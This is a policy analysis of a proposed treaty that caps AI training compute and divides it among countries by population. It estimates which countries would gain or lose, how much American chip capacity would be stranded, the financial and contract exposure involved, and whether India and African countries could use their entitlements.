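Singapore, the UAE and probably Malaysia would lose because they have attracted far more computing power than their populations would entitle them to. Singapore would lose at most 1.4 percentage points of the world total, but it might have to give up as large a fraction of its own compute as the United States. Singapore would avoid a loss only if it had fewer than 14,000 H100-equivalents, and the UAE only if it had fewer than 28,000.

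Malaysia's result is the least certain of the three. The cloud company Megaspeed's chips alone could roughly equal or exceed the country's entitlement of 0.44 percent, but if many of them have since gone to China, Malaysia might not lose any compute.

Planned data centres would increase the losses. The proposed campus in Abu Dhabi could have 20 million H100-equivalents in 2030. For the UAE to be entitled to train on all of them, the world cap would have to be about 14 billion H100-equivalents, roughly 700 times the present total.

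These results would change if a treaty charged each training run to the developer's home country. Poleg's *Where frontier AI compute is concentrated* divides the estimated training compute of notable models by country and finds that the United States and China account for nearly all of it. Japan and the European Union would clearly gain, because their developers use so little. Singapore and the UAE might gain as well, since training by foreign companies in their data centres would count against other countries' entitlements. The United States would probably lose about as much as it would if compute were counted by location. Epoch AI estimates that five American companies own about 71 percent of the world's AI compute, although some of them rent part of it to foreign developers.

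### Updating the total to the end of 2026

The figure of 20 million H100-equivalents probably describes the end of 2025, and the total has grown a lot since. Voronoi's *The Companies That Sell the Most AI Chips* shows that the main manufacturers shipped about 4.5 million H100-equivalents in the last quarter of 2025. If quarterly sales kept growing 2.5-fold a year, the rate You found, manufacturers would deliver about 33 million in 2026, bringing the total to 53 million.

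Broadcom's shipments of Google's chips support this projection. Those chips accounted for 976,000 H100-equivalents in the last quarter of 2025, and at the same growth rate they would reach 1.9 million in the third quarter of 2026. Epoch AI estimates that Broadcom shipped about 2 million that quarter. But Nvidia affects the total more because it accounts for about two-thirds of shipments, and its sales may have grown at a different rate.

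| | Holding, total of 20 million | Entitlement, total of 20 million | Holding, total of 53 million | Entitlement, total of 53 million |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 14.4 million | 0.84 million | 38 million | 2.2 million |
| China | 2 million | 3.4 million | 5.3 million | 9.0 million |
| India | 0.06–0.3 million | 3.6 million | 0.2–0.8 million | 9.4 million |
| Sub-Saharan Africa | under 0.06 million | 3.1 million | under 0.16 million | 8.3 million |

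The larger total multiplies every amount by about 2.7 without changing the shares. An error in the total would also scale every amount equally. Epoch AI notes that most of its 90 percent intervals for chip sales extend about 1.5-fold in either direction. If the total were off by that much, the United States could now hold anywhere from 10 to 22 million H100-equivalents, but its entitlement would still be about one-seventeenth of its holding.

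Changes in the shares themselves matter more. The United States obtained 78 percent of new compute in the first half of 2026. If it did so again in the second half, its share of the total would rise from 72 to about 74 percent by the end of the year, and its loss would grow to 70 percentage points. Waiting another year to negotiate would probably make the American loss larger.

### The cap at which a country keeps its present level

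Under a large enough cap, even the United States could do as much training as it does now. The necessary size follows from the two shares:

**break-even cap = present world total × (share of compute ÷ share of population)**

The United States has 72 percent of the compute and 4.2 percent of the world's population, so to keep its present amount under a per-capita division, the cap would have to be about 17 times the present total (72 ÷ 4.2), or about 340 million H100-equivalents. If the American share of compute is between 70 and 78 percent, the multiple is between 17 and 19.

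The world could have that many chips soon. At the 3.3-fold yearly growth that Epoch AI measured since 2022, the total would grow 17-fold in 2.4 years. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* estimates that the world's stock tripled in 2025, and at that rate it would take 2.6 years. At the most recent rate, 2.6-fold a year, it would take three years. Growth could slow further. The same article points out that spending on AI infrastructure is already approaching $1 trillion a year, and that speeding up chip production would require dramatic economic changes.

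The United States would still lose most of its potential training if governments waited for the total to grow, because American holdings would grow too. Suppose that in about three years the world has 340 million H100-equivalents and governments set the cap at that level. The United States would be entitled to 14.4 million, the same number it has today. But if its share stayed at 72 percent, it would have about 250 million by then, and the rule would take away 94 percent of its potential training.

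By the same formula, China breaks even at a cap of about 59 percent of the present world total, with a range of 41 to 88 percent. Under any smaller cap, China would have a larger share of the world's training compute than now but could do less training than its present chips allow. India breaks even at only 2 to 8 percent, and sub-Saharan Africa at under 2 percent.

These multiples assume that all chips are used for training all year, and they fall in proportion if fewer are. If every country used a quarter of its chips for training, the American break-even cap would be a little over 4 times the present total, and the Chinese cap would be about 15 percent of that total.

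To illustrate how differently a strict limit would work, the table uses a cap of 10²⁸ FLOP, about 4 percent of what the present chips could do. It compares each country's entitlement under that cap with the capacity of all its chips, including those used for inference.

| | Entitlement under a cap of 10²⁸ FLOP, in H100-equivalents | Present holding | Entitlement as a share of holding |
|---|---|---|---|
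| United States | 33,000 | 14.4 million | 0.2% |
| China | 135,000 | 2 million | 7% |
| India | 141,000 | 60,000–300,000 | 47–235% |
| Sub-Saharan Africa | 125,000 | under 60,000 | more than 200% |

China would have to reduce its training if it now uses more than 7 percent of its compute on it. Whether India would have unused entitlement depends on how much compute it really has. The United States would be limited to the equivalent of one fairly large cluster running all year. A government that wanted to slow AI development would probably favour a cap roughly like this, since one equal to the present total would hardly restrict the world's training. Under such a cap, the United States and China would both have to cut back, though China would be allowed four times as much training.

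### Entitlements measured in frontier training runs

A training run of 10²⁶ FLOP is a useful yardstick for whether an entitlement, measured in H100-equivalents, is enough to build a competitive model. Such a run would take about 8,000 H100s a full year, or 96,000 a month. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (December 2026), Anthropic reports that it trained most of its 2026 Claude models, including some that advanced the frontier, with less than 10²⁶ FLOP each.

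If the cap equalled the present world total, each country would be entitled to 3 × 10¹⁹ FLOP per person, so a country of 3.3 million people could do one such run a year. Singapore could do nearly two. If the cap were 1 percent of that level, a country would need 330 million people to do one run a year. Only India, China and, barely, the United States have that many.

| Country or region | Runs a year, cap equal to the present total | Runs a year, cap of 10²⁸ FLOP | Runs a year, cap at 1% of the present total |
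|---|---|---|---|
| India | 450 | 18 | 4.5 |
| China | 430 | 17 | 4.3 |
| Sub-Saharan Africa | 400 | 16 | 4.0 |
| European Union | 140 | 5.4 | 1.4 |
| United States | 106 | 4.2 | 1.1 |
| Indonesia | 87 | 3.5 | 0.9 |
| Nigeria | 74 | 2.9 | 0.7 |
| Brazil | 65 | 2.6 | 0.6 |
| Japan | 37 | 1.5 | 0.4 |
| United Arab Emirates | 3.5 | 0.14 | 0.04 |
| Singapore | 1.8 | 0.07 | 0.02 |

A cap of 10²⁸ FLOP would allow 100 of these runs worldwide, so a country's number of runs would equal its percentage of the world's population. Nineteen countries could do at least one a year, the smallest being Germany, with 83.6 million people. Sub-Saharan Africa's sixteen runs would be split among dozens of governments, and only Nigeria, Ethiopia and the Democratic Republic of the Congo could do a full run each year on their own. Only Germany could do so in the European Union.

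Most countries could not train larger models. The largest known training run, according to Epoch AI, was for xAI's Grok 4, at about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP. With a cap at 1 percent of the present total, even India would have to save its entitlement for more than a year to train a model of that size, if the treaty allowed saving. With a cap of 10²⁸ FLOP, India and China could each train three a year, and the United States would have slightly too little compute to train one.

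The number of countries that could do a run depends on how much useful work a chip does. If each chip does two and a half times as much, as Scher and colleagues assume, a cap at 1 percent of the present total would allow a 10²⁶ FLOP run for every 132 million people, and eleven countries could do one instead of three. A treaty that set the cap in FLOP would avoid this uncertainty. Countries would still need more than 10²⁶ FLOP to produce a model of that size, since experiments and failed runs would count too. Several companies in the United States would have to share the country's entitlement, which under the strictest of these caps would cover one final run and almost no research.

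## Estimating how much existing capacity would be stranded

Stranded capacity means chips and data centres that lose their planned use, and some or all of their value, because of the cap. If the cap equalled the world's current training compute, the population rule would cut American training by 94 percent. A smaller share of American chips would sit idle, because many already only run models for users, and chips barred from training can do the same. The amount stranded depends on how much American compute now goes to training and on how much owners could earn by putting the displaced chips to other work.

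### From lost training rights to displaced chips

Suppose a country does a share *s* of the world's training and has a share *p* of the world's people. If the cap equals present training, the country may continue a fraction p/s of what it does now and has to stop the rest. If training takes up a fraction *T* of the country's compute, the share of its capacity that must find another use is:

**displaced share = T × (1 − p/s)**

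The United States has 4.2 percent of the world's population and about 72 percent of its AI compute, so about 94 percent of its training compute would exceed its allotment. If training uses 30 percent of American compute, about 28 percent of the country's total compute would need another use. If training uses 60 percent, the figure is about 57 percent. The rule displaces nothing in countries such as China and India, whose share of population is larger than their share of compute.

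The figure of 72 percent assumes that every country devotes the same fraction of its chips to training. The true American share is probably higher, since Poleg attributes nearly all the training compute of notable models to the United States and China. But raising s to 90 percent moves the bracketed term only from 0.94 to 0.95, so the result depends almost entirely on T.

A stricter cap displaces more chips. If governments set the cap at a fraction k of present training, the formula becomes T × (1 − k × p/s), which reaches its maximum, T, under a complete ban on training (k = 0). The last column of the table uses the illustrative cap of 10²⁸ FLOP, under which the United States could train on only 0.2 percent of its chips.

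| Share of compute needing another use | T = 30% | T = 40% | T = 60% | T = 40%, cap of 10²⁸ FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 28% | 38% | 57% | 40% |
| China | 0 | 0 | 0 | 33% |
| European Union | 0–3% | 0–4% | 0–6% | 33–36% |
| Malaysia | 4–26% | 5–34% | 7–51% | 36–39% |
| United Arab Emirates | 16–28% | 21–38% | 32–57% | 38–40% |
| Singapore | 23–29% | 31–38% | 46–57% | 39–40% |
| India | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

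The ranges reflect uncertainty about how much each country holds. The strict cap makes little difference to the United States, which would lose nearly all its training anyway. For China, the strict cap would displace a third of its chips, up from none.

### How much compute goes to training

No government or company publishes T for a whole country. The best evidence comes from a few AI developers whose spending on research and development (R&D) compute and on inference has become public, mostly through press reports and stock-market filings.

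| Developer and period | R&D compute | Inference compute | R&D share |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, 2024 | $4–5 billion | $1.8 billion | 69–74% |
| OpenAI, 2025 | about $8 billion | about $8 billion | about 50% |
| Anthropic, 2025 | $4.1 billion | $2.7 billion | 60% |
| Anthropic, first half of 2026 | about $6.5 billion | $2.4 billion | about 73% |
| MiniMax, first nine months of 2025 | $142 million | $38 million | 79% |
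| Z.ai, first half of 2025 | $183 million | $9 million | 95% |

The OpenAI figures for 2024 come from press reports that Epoch AI collected. Their total is uncertain because it includes $1 billion of research compute whose cost OpenAI spread over several years. For 2025, Epoch AI finds a roughly even split, although it elsewhere assumes that inference took only 40 percent. Epoch AI compiled the 2025 figures for Anthropic from reporting by *The Information*, and those for the Chinese developers MiniMax and Z.ai from their share prospectuses.

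In the first half of 2026, Anthropic spent about $6.5 billion on compute and infrastructure beyond what it used to serve customers, most of it presumably for research and training. This estimate subtracts the $2.4 billion spent on serving customers, reported in *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute* (Kahn, 2026), from the total compute and infrastructure expense of $8.945 billion, reported in *Anthropic Filing Shows $8.945 Billion in Compute and Infrastructure Expense* (EconoTimes, 2026). Kahn also reports $9.7 billion for R&D computing and infrastructure, but that figure must include other costs because it exceeds the total.

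These developers use a larger share of their compute for training than the country as a whole does. Epoch AI estimates that the five developers with the most compute probably used less than half of the world's total at the end of 2025. Much of the rest runs open-weight models (which anyone can download), recommendation systems and the products of smaller companies.

By Epoch AI's median estimates, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic, Meta Superintelligence Labs and SpaceXAI together used 6.1 million H100-equivalents. If chips take three months to go from sale to operation, about 16 million of the world's 20 million were running at the time, and the American share of 72 percent comes to 11.5 million. If the five companies kept all their compute in the United States, they used a little over half of the American total. If 50 to 60 percent of that went to R&D, their training and research took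 up roughly 27 to 32 percent of American compute.

The other 5.4 million H100-equivalents also did some training. Meta, for example, uses thousands of chips to train the models that choose posts and advertisements, and a cap on all AI training would cover that work. If between a tenth and a half of this capacity went to training, T would be 31 to 55 percent. A higher R&D share at the large developers, like Anthropic's in 2026, would raise T to about 60 percent. A reasonable middle value is 40 percent, which corresponds to training taking 55 percent of capacity at the five developers and a quarter elsewhere.

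Two outside estimates are close to that. SemiAnalysis, an industry research firm cited by Epoch AI, puts DeepMind's training at roughly 40 percent of all Google's compute. Futurum (2026), a consultancy, attributes 41 percent of spending on infrastructure for AI platforms to training. The market Futurum covers is worth only about $39 billion, a small part of AI spending, so its agreement with the other figures means little. Futurum projects that training will fall to 28 percent by 2030, which is plausible if more people use AI agents. OpenAI's R&D share fell from about 70 to 50 percent in a year, but Anthropic's seems to have risen while its revenue grew more than tenfold.

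### Work that is hard to classify

All the estimates above treat R&D compute as training, but most of it does not go into the final run that produces a released model. In *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, Denain and Wu (2026) compared three developers' R&D compute budgets with the estimated cost of their final runs. Final runs took 9.6 percent of the budget at OpenAI, 12.3 percent at Z.ai and 22.6 percent at MiniMax.

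If the treaty counted only final runs, T would fall from 40 percent to between 4 and 9 percent, and the rule would displace less than a tenth of American chips. But this rule would be easy to evade, because a company could do most of its learning in experiments before an efficient final run. A treaty meant to limit AI development would need the broad definition, which would displace more chips.

Reinforcement learning makes the boundary between training and inference especially hard to draw. A model attempts a task many times, a grader scores the attempts, and the training software adjusts the model to make the better ones more likely. Generating these attempts, called rollouts, is the same computation as answering a customer, and it accounts for much of the compute in reinforcement learning. If the treaty exempted rollouts as inference, developers would have a strong reason to put more of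 their training into them. If it counted them as training, inspectors would have to tell them apart from ordinary answers generated on identical chips.

*Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Dean and Larsen, 2026) proposes a way to make that distinction. Companies would log every workload and, for inference, record whether the output feeds into training. AI and human reviewers would then sort the work into "capabilities" (anything that makes models more capable, including rollouts and the generation of training data) and other uses. Answers given to customers and later used for training would get their own category. An outside auditor would check the totals.

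The worked example gives capabilities research 66 percent of a company's compute without restrictions and 20 percent with them, while the share that serves customers rises to 51 percent. These numbers illustrate what a disclosure might look like and are not evidence for T, but they help show how severe the population rule would be. A company that now used 66 percent of its compute for training would have to cut that to about 4 percent if the American reduction fell equally on all American companies.

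Dean and Larsen think thorough auditing could limit the error to about 6 percent, even if companies tried to cheat. If that means 6 percent of a company's compute, auditing would be too imprecise for the United States. At a T of 40 percent, the country could lawfully use only 2.3 percent of its compute for training, which is less than half the possible error.

Coding agents raise a similar problem. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* reports that OpenAI researchers' use of them, valued at customer prices, has recently doubled about every month. The agents run finished models, but their work helps build the next ones, so Dean and Larsen would count it as capabilities research. Under that definition, T could rise even if the number of training runs stayed the same.

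The spending figures reflect how long companies rent chips, but the cap counts the operations those chips perform. As Denain and Wu point out, experiments often leave chips waiting for data or for the next job. An hour of experiments therefore uses less entitlement than an hour of a final run, and a developer that used its research chips inefficiently could keep more of them than the formula implies.

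### Whether inference could absorb the freed chips

At a T of 40 percent, the rule would displace about 5.4 million of America's 14.4 million H100-equivalents. If the rest of the world also used 40 percent of its chips for training, the supply available for inference and similar work would rise 45 percent, from 12 million to 17.4 million. Owners would have to cut prices until customers found uses for all of it.

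How far prices fell would depend on the elasticity of demand, the percentage by which use increases when the price falls by 1 percent. With a constant elasticity:

**new price ÷ old price = (new supply ÷ old supply)^(−1 ÷ elasticity)**

The table combines this formula with a rental price of $1.45 an hour, or about $12,700 a year, for each H100-equivalent. That price is the middle of the range that Epoch AI derives from a survey of three-year contracts in August 2025. Each cell shows the fall in the rental price and the yearly loss to the world's chip owners. The loss is what training customers used to pay, plus the drop in income from chips that were already doing inference, minus what owners gain from the additional use.

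| T | Added supply for inference | Elasticity of 2 | Elasticity of 1 | Elasticity of 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 29% | 12%, $27 billion | 23%, $52 billion | 40%, $92 billion |
| 40% | 45% | 17%, $38 billion | 31%, $69 billion | 53%, $116 billion |
| 60% | 102% | 30%, $61 billion | 50%, $103 billion | 75%, $155 billion |

Users of AI would gain much of what owners lost, because they would pay less for the same service. The table leaves out any increase in training by other countries, most of which have too few chips to use their new entitlements soon. American developers could keep some chips in training by buying permits abroad.

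The market's recent growth suggests that customers could absorb this much compute. The world's stock has been growing 2.6-fold a year, so a 45 percent increase equals about five months of ordinary growth. At a T of 60 percent, the increase would equal about nine months of growth. Epoch AI found that rental prices for AI chips rose about 30 percent in the first months of 2026 despite the growing supply, so demand has kept up so far. At those higher prices, the losses in the table would be about 30 percent larger.

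Epoch AI estimates that the world's capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6-fold in a year, while raw computing power grew 2.6-fold. Developers could also use spare chips to let existing models work longer on each problem, which often improves the answers.

But demand for training also helped raise chip rental prices. Epoch AI names Anthropic and OpenAI as the most likely causes of the shortage, and both rent chips both for research and to serve customers. Inference demand may also weaken without new models, because much of its recent growth came from customers adopting better coding agents. *Anthropic*, a profile by the research firm Sacra, shows the company's revenue growing 144 percent in the second quarter of 2026 and 47 percent in the third, so growth was slowing even without a cap on training.

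No good measurement of the elasticity exists. According to Sacra, Anthropic estimated that price cuts lowered its revenue by about $600 million between those two quarters, but revenue still rose by $5.4 billion. Usage clearly grew a lot, but new products and new customers would have raised it even at the old prices.

In November 2026, Asian data centres that were looking for American customers accepted lower rental prices for Nvidia's B300 chips, according to Stan. The population rule would probably have a similar effect on a larger scale, leaving few chips idle for long and lowering rental prices by perhaps a sixth to a third.

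The networking in large training clusters would lose more value than the chips. This expensive equipment lets tens of thousands of chips work on one model. Inference needs fast communication only within small groups of chips, so few customers would need the connections the cluster's owner paid for.

### Investment, debt and long leases

Companies are investing so much in AI data centres that even a temporary fall in prices would be costly. *The Compute Coalition* (Phillips-Robins and Winter-Levy, 2026) puts capital spending in 2026 at about $670 billion for the largest American technology companies and almost $1 trillion worldwide. Most of the cost of a data centre is computing equipment, which loses value much faster than the building or its grid connection.

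Cloud companies typically write off servers over five or six years. The world's stock of AI compute is growing so quickly that about 60 percent of it is less than a year old, and the average age is about one year. If a rule took effect suddenly, owners who use a five-year schedule would therefore still have to recover roughly four-fifths of what they paid.

Research on stranded fossil-fuel assets offers a method for estimating the loss. Analysts compare the profits owners expect from an oil field or power plant with the profits they could still earn under a climate policy. The loss is the difference, in today's money. The amount an owner originally paid matters only for the accounts. Analysts then trace the loss through companies to their lenders and shareholders.

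For AI chips, the method gives very different totals depending on how long prices stay low. With a 40 percent T and an elasticity of 1, owners lose $69 billion a year. If rental prices stayed at the lower level for the four years that an average chip has left, the loss would be about $275 billion before discounting. If buyers responded by ordering fewer new chips, and prices recovered steadily over five months, owners would lose about $14 billion, and much of the damage would fall on Nvidia, Broadcom and other suppliers, who would lose orders for about 5.4 million H100-equivalents.

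The comparison with fossil fuels overstates the problem in some respects. Coal has little use if nobody may burn it, but a training chip can be used for inference, which means serving users, as soon as its operator installs the software. A coal plant can run for forty years, so a climate policy may remove decades of expected income, whereas a chip would lose most of its value within a few years even without a cap. Data-centre buildings and grid connections also last for decades, but inference needs them too. Owners would pay for electricity they could not use only if the chips stood idle.

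Contracts determine who takes the first loss. Developers rent most of their compute, and many have to pay for it whether they use it or not. Anthropic is the best-documented case. Kahn reports that it had promised cloud providers at least $475 billion and owed much of this regardless of use, while its own customers could cut back or leave with little or no notice. According to Sacra's account of the amended prospectus, total commitments had reached $895 billion by November. About half falls due before 2031, including $69.8 billion in the twelve months after September 2026, and nearly all the rest falls due between 2031 and 2045. Anthropic had $146.6 billion in cash, short-term investments and available credit, so it could pay the first year's bill even if its revenue fell sharply. Later payments would depend on inference revenue.

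Some of the compute would be easier to give up. Forlini (2026), in *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute*, reports that Anthropic's compute contracts last from one to twenty years. Sacra mentions $5 billion of expensive short-term compute in the third quarter of 2026, about half of Anthropic's compute spending that quarter. If Anthropic let such rentals expire, the loss would pass to the companies that own the chips. Forlini also reports that Anthropic has software that assigns work to chips from Amazon, Google, Nvidia and AMD, which would make it easier to switch chips from training to serving customers.

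Lenders come next. Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026) describes a $34.5 billion loan for more than a gigawatt of Google's TPUs. A company set up for the purpose buys the chips and leases them to Anthropic for five years, and the lease payments repay the investors. If Anthropic stopped paying, the losses would fall in this order:

- The leasing company, with Broadcom's help, could find another tenant or sell the chips.
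- Investors who lent $4.5 billion at 8.5 percent interest would be last in line for the proceeds and have no guarantee.
- Broadcom, which helps make the chips, would cover what the sale failed to repay of the other $30 billion, up to a reported $29 billion.
- The senior investors, who lent that $30 billion at lower interest, would lose money only if the sale and Broadcom's guarantee both fell short.

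The buildings have separate loans. Investors lent about $15.2 billion for five data centres that the operator Fluidstack will rent and pass on to Anthropic. Google has promised to cover part of the losses if Fluidstack stops paying. At one of the sites, in New York State, the initial lease runs for ten years, twice as long as the lease on the chips.

These arrangements protect lenders well if one tenant fails while others still want its chips. But a treaty would affect every American developer at once. Lenders would have to sell chips into a market full of other displaced chips, and Broadcom might have to honour its guarantee just as its own orders fell. Governments could shift part of the loss to taxpayers by compensating owners, and the amount of compensation would become one of the terms to negotiate.

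### An immediate cut and a phase-in

If the rule took effect overnight, owners would need time to move chips from training to paying customers. In *The Compute Coalition*, Phillips-Robins and Winter-Levy estimate that a one-year delay in opening costs a 100-megawatt American data centre more than $500 million over its life. At roughly 900 H100-equivalents per megawatt, 5.4 million H100-equivalents need about 6 gigawatts. If a year of idleness cost as much as a year of delay, leaving them all unused for a year would cost more than $30 billion.

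A gradual transition would strand much less capacity because new chips soon outnumber old ones. If the stock grew 2.6-fold a year, today's chips would make up 38 percent of it after one year, 15 percent after two and 6 percent after three. If the United States kept its training compute at the present amount and used all its additional chips for inference, training would fall from 40 percent of American compute to 15 percent after one year, 6 percent after two and 2.3 percent after three. No chip would have to change its use.

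That last figure is exactly what the population formula would allow if the cap had grown as fast as the world's stock. With a three-year phase-in and a growing cap, the rule would therefore strand almost none of today's American capacity. The United States would still give up future growth in its training, which could matter more to it than the value of the chips.

A government that wanted to slow AI down would prefer a fixed cap, which would require American training compute to fall in absolute terms. The United States would have to take about 1.1 million H100-equivalents out of training each year for five years. That is less than 5 percent of the roughly 23 million it would add in the first year at present growth rates, and many of the old chips would need replacing by the fifth year anyway.

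All this depends on the world's stock of chips continuing to grow. If it grew only 1.5-fold a year, today's chips would still be 30 percent of the total after three years, and American training, if held constant, would take seven years to fall to the permitted share. The rule itself might slow construction, since some investors are funding data centres in the expectation of better models. Slower construction would leave fewer new data centres to be stranded, but existing ones would remain a larger share of the total for longer.

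A phase-in would help less with long contracts. Chips bought in 2026 will be nearly worn out by 2031, but about half of Anthropic's commitments fall due after 2030. Forlini reports that $125 billion to $150 billion of Anthropic's agreements cover capacity that starts between 2028 and 2031. Announcing the limits early would let companies renegotiate such contracts or avoid signing more of them. It would also give companies a reason to train as much as possible before the limits took effect, unless an interim cap applied from the day governments signed the treaty.

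## Judging whether India and sub-Saharan Africa could use their entitlements

An entitlement gives permission to train AI models but does not supply chips, electricity or engineers. Dividing by population would give India and sub-Saharan Africa together about a third of the world's permitted training, but they have less than 2 percent of its AI compute. Under a strict cap, India could soon host enough chips to use its entitlement, though foreign companies would run most of them. Most African countries would first need new data centres and a steadier power supply.

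### What a country needs in order to train

The World Bank names four foundations for benefiting from AI: connectivity, compute, context (including training data) and competency (digital skills). Training a large model also takes a lot of money and power. The table lists six requirements for one training run of 10²⁶ FLOP a year. The cost is based on Nvidia's B200 chip, which does roughly the work of two and a half H100s and, according to The Core, lists at $30,000 to $40,000.

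| Requirement | What one run of 10²⁶ FLOP a year takes |
|---|---|
| Installed chips | 8,000 H100-equivalents that are not busy serving users |
| Electricity | About 9 megawatts, day and night |
| Capital | $95–130 million for the chips, plus servers, a building and new chips about every five years |
| Engineers | A team that has trained a large model before |
| Network links | Very fast connections between the chips, and ordinary fibre to the outside world |
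| Access to imports | A willing seller, and an export licence if the seller's government requires one |

### India's subsidised chips

India's government set up the IndiaAI Mission in 2024 with a five-year budget of ₹104 billion (about $1.07 billion). The Mission mostly signs up private cloud companies that own GPUs (the type of chip Nvidia sells for AI) instead of buying chips itself, and pays up to 40 percent of approved users' bills. Outlook Respawn reports that the Mission's online portal has more than 38,000 GPUs. If all of them were H100s and ran training all year, they could use about 27 percent of India's entitlement under a cap of 10²⁸ FLOP, or about 1 percent under a cap equal to the full capacity of the world's present chips.

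Most of these chips are idle. Suppliers had committed 33,099 GPUs, and the Mission had assigned 12,638 of them to users, who were running only 7,418, or 22 percent of those committed. These figures come from an *Economic Times* report on a letter from the Mission to its suppliers, as relayed by veda.ng, a personal site that compares official and press figures. The Takshashila Institution's *Democratising Compute in India* (2026) gives a higher count of 15,114 GPUs in use out of about 40,000, with just over 300 users. The Centre for Society and Policy (2026), at the Indian Institute of Science, found that the Mission had allocated 22,754 by November 2025. These sources probably count different things, since a user can hold an allocation without running anything on it.

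Price can't be the whole explanation. The Centre for Society and Policy calculates that a subsidised user can pay as little as ₹70 an hour for a GPU, while large international clouds charge ₹325 or more for an A100, an older Nvidia chip.

In October 2026, the research firm Rhodium Group's *Hyperscaler Heaven* concluded that India is building AI compute faster than it can use it, and that domestic capacity is severely underused despite the subsidised rates. It attributes this mainly to weak domestic demand. A senior official also told Business Standard that there isn't enough uptake of GPUs in India (*Successful GPU bidders likely to offer compute capacity to global firms*, 2026).

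Other accounts put more of the blame on how the programme works. TelecomLive's *Underused GPUs raise questions about IndiaAI capacity build-out* (2026) cites slow installation, slow allocation and users' lack of money. According to the Takshashila Institution, researchers need a record of cited publications, startups need official recognition and AI experience, and everyone has to submit a detailed proposal. Requests for less than 5,000 GPU-hours get automatic approval each month, but a committee reviews larger ones. A run of 10²⁶ FLOP would take about 70 million GPU-hours on H100s, 14,000 times the limit for automatic approval.

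The difference matters for the population rule because a government can simplify its forms within months, but demand for training depends on companies having the money and customers to build models. Both problems are probably real, but money looks like the harder one for large models. At the Mission's H100 price of about ₹140 an hour, a run of 10²⁶ FLOP would cost ₹9.7 billion, or $100 million, of which the developer would pay at least $60 million after the subsidy. The Mission had received only ₹4 billion from the government by February 2026, according to veda.ng.

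India has engineers who can train models. ANI's *IndiaAI Mission* (2026) reports that the government has selected 20 proposals for Indian foundation models and the startup Sarvam AI has released models with 30 billion and 105 billion parameters. According to press reports collected by veda.ng, Sarvam got access to 4,096 H100s for six months. At the conversion rate given earlier, that is enough for about 2.6 × 10²⁵ FLOP, or roughly 1.5 percent of what India could use each year under the 10²⁸ cap. India would need about seventy projects of that size a year to use its full allowance. Rhodium Group notes that Indian attempts to build frontier models from scratch have run into difficulties.

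The government is now trying to keep its suppliers in business. According to Business Standard, it will buy five years of computing time on 10,000 new GPUs and hand it out as users apply. It will probably also encourage suppliers to rent chips to customers anywhere in the world at commercial rates.

### Foreign companies in Indian data centres

India's private data centres are almost full. ProKerala's *India's data centre capacity expected to jump to 6 GW by 2029* (2026) reports an estimate by the property firm JLL that India had 1.6 gigawatts of capacity in June 2026, with 2.8 percent vacant. Vacancy measures unrented space, so it doesn't show how heavily the machines inside are used. The contrast with the Mission's idle GPUs is still large, and much of it is due to who the customers are.

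Investors have committed more than $300 billion to Indian data centres in a year, according to Rhodium Group. ANI's *India Emerges as Global Data Centre Hub* (2026) puts the share of Google, Microsoft and Amazon at $80.5 billion. Foreign cloud providers get a tax holiday until 2047, and Indian states offer concessions on land and power. Rhodium Group expects the data centres to serve mainly global cloud companies. It also says Chinese developers are short of compute and would like to rent spare Indian capacity if US export controls allow it.

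These plans could give India enough chips. IANS's *India Data Centre Capacity to Hit 12 GW by 2030* (2026) reports an estimate by the consultancy Wood Mackenzie that India had 275 megawatts of data-centre capacity dedicated to AI in 2025 and will have 6,546 by 2030. At roughly 900 H100-equivalents per megawatt, the 2025 capacity could hold about 250,000 H100-equivalents. India's entitlement under the 10²⁸ cap is 141,000, so India could use all of it if a little over half of that capacity were used only for training. The 2030 capacity could hold about 5.9 million, which is more than India's entitlement of 3.6 million under a cap fixed at the present world total. But if the cap rose with the world's stock of chips, India would have to build faster than other countries to catch up.

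India has enough generating capacity, in principle, to run its entitlement of 3.6 million H100-equivalents, which would take about 4 gigawatts, less than 1 percent of the country's total. In the second quarter of 2026, according to Rhodium Group, India wasted more than 8,100 gigawatt-hours of solar power because the grid couldn't carry it. Averaged over the quarter, that is 3.7 gigawatts, nearly enough for the whole entitlement. But a training cluster also needs power at night, so operators would need batteries or other power stations as well as new transmission lines.

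Construction may also fall behind the forecasts. A typical project needs 30 to 40 approvals. According to Hsiao's *Indian states begins to tighten screws on data centers* (2026), actual investment has fallen sharply since June, as courts, residents and state governments question projects' use of land, water and the grid. The Core estimates that import duty makes AI chips 25 to 30 percent more expensive in India. At list price, B200s for an entitlement of 3.6 million H100-equivalents would cost $43–58 billion before duty, which only the foreign cloud companies seem likely to spend. B200s for the 10²⁸ cap would cost about $2 billion, roughly twice the Mission's five-year budget.

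If Google trained a model in India, the country would be using its entitlement in the legal sense, but Google would own the model. The Core describes Indian operators that lease space to large cloud companies as essentially property and power businesses, while foreign firms keep the more profitable software and customer relationships. The tax holiday reduces the public's share further. The World Bank's *World Development Report 2026* (2026) warns that too many such deals can leave the public with the risks while companies take much of the return.

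India could change this by attaching conditions to the use of its entitlement. The Tony Blair Institute's *Powering AI in the Global South* (2024) recommends that governments reserve part of the capacity in new data centres for local startups and researchers. Under the population rule, India would have a strong bargaining position because American companies would be looking for somewhere to train legally. But the reserved capacity would help only if Indian developers wanted it, and so far they have left most of the Mission's GPUs unused.

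### Five African countries

Sub-Saharan Africa has about fifty countries, and each government would receive its own entitlement. The table covers five of them, with power requirements calculated at the same ratio of 900 H100-equivalents per megawatt. The grid figures are approximate.

| Country | Entitlement under a cap of 10²⁸ FLOP, in H100-equivalents | Power needed | Entitlement under a cap equal to the present total | Power needed | National electricity supply |
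|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nigeria | 23,000 | 26 MW | 580,000 | 640 MW | 4–5 GW usually reaches the grid |
| Ethiopia | 13,000 | 15 MW | 330,000 | 370 MW | About 5 GW from one new dam alone |
| DR Congo | 11,000 | 12 MW | 280,000 | 310 MW | About 3 GW installed |
| South Africa | 6,300 | 7 MW | 160,000 | 180 MW | Over 50 GW installed, much of it often out of service |
| Kenya | 5,600 | 6 MW | 140,000 | 160 MW | Over 3 GW installed |

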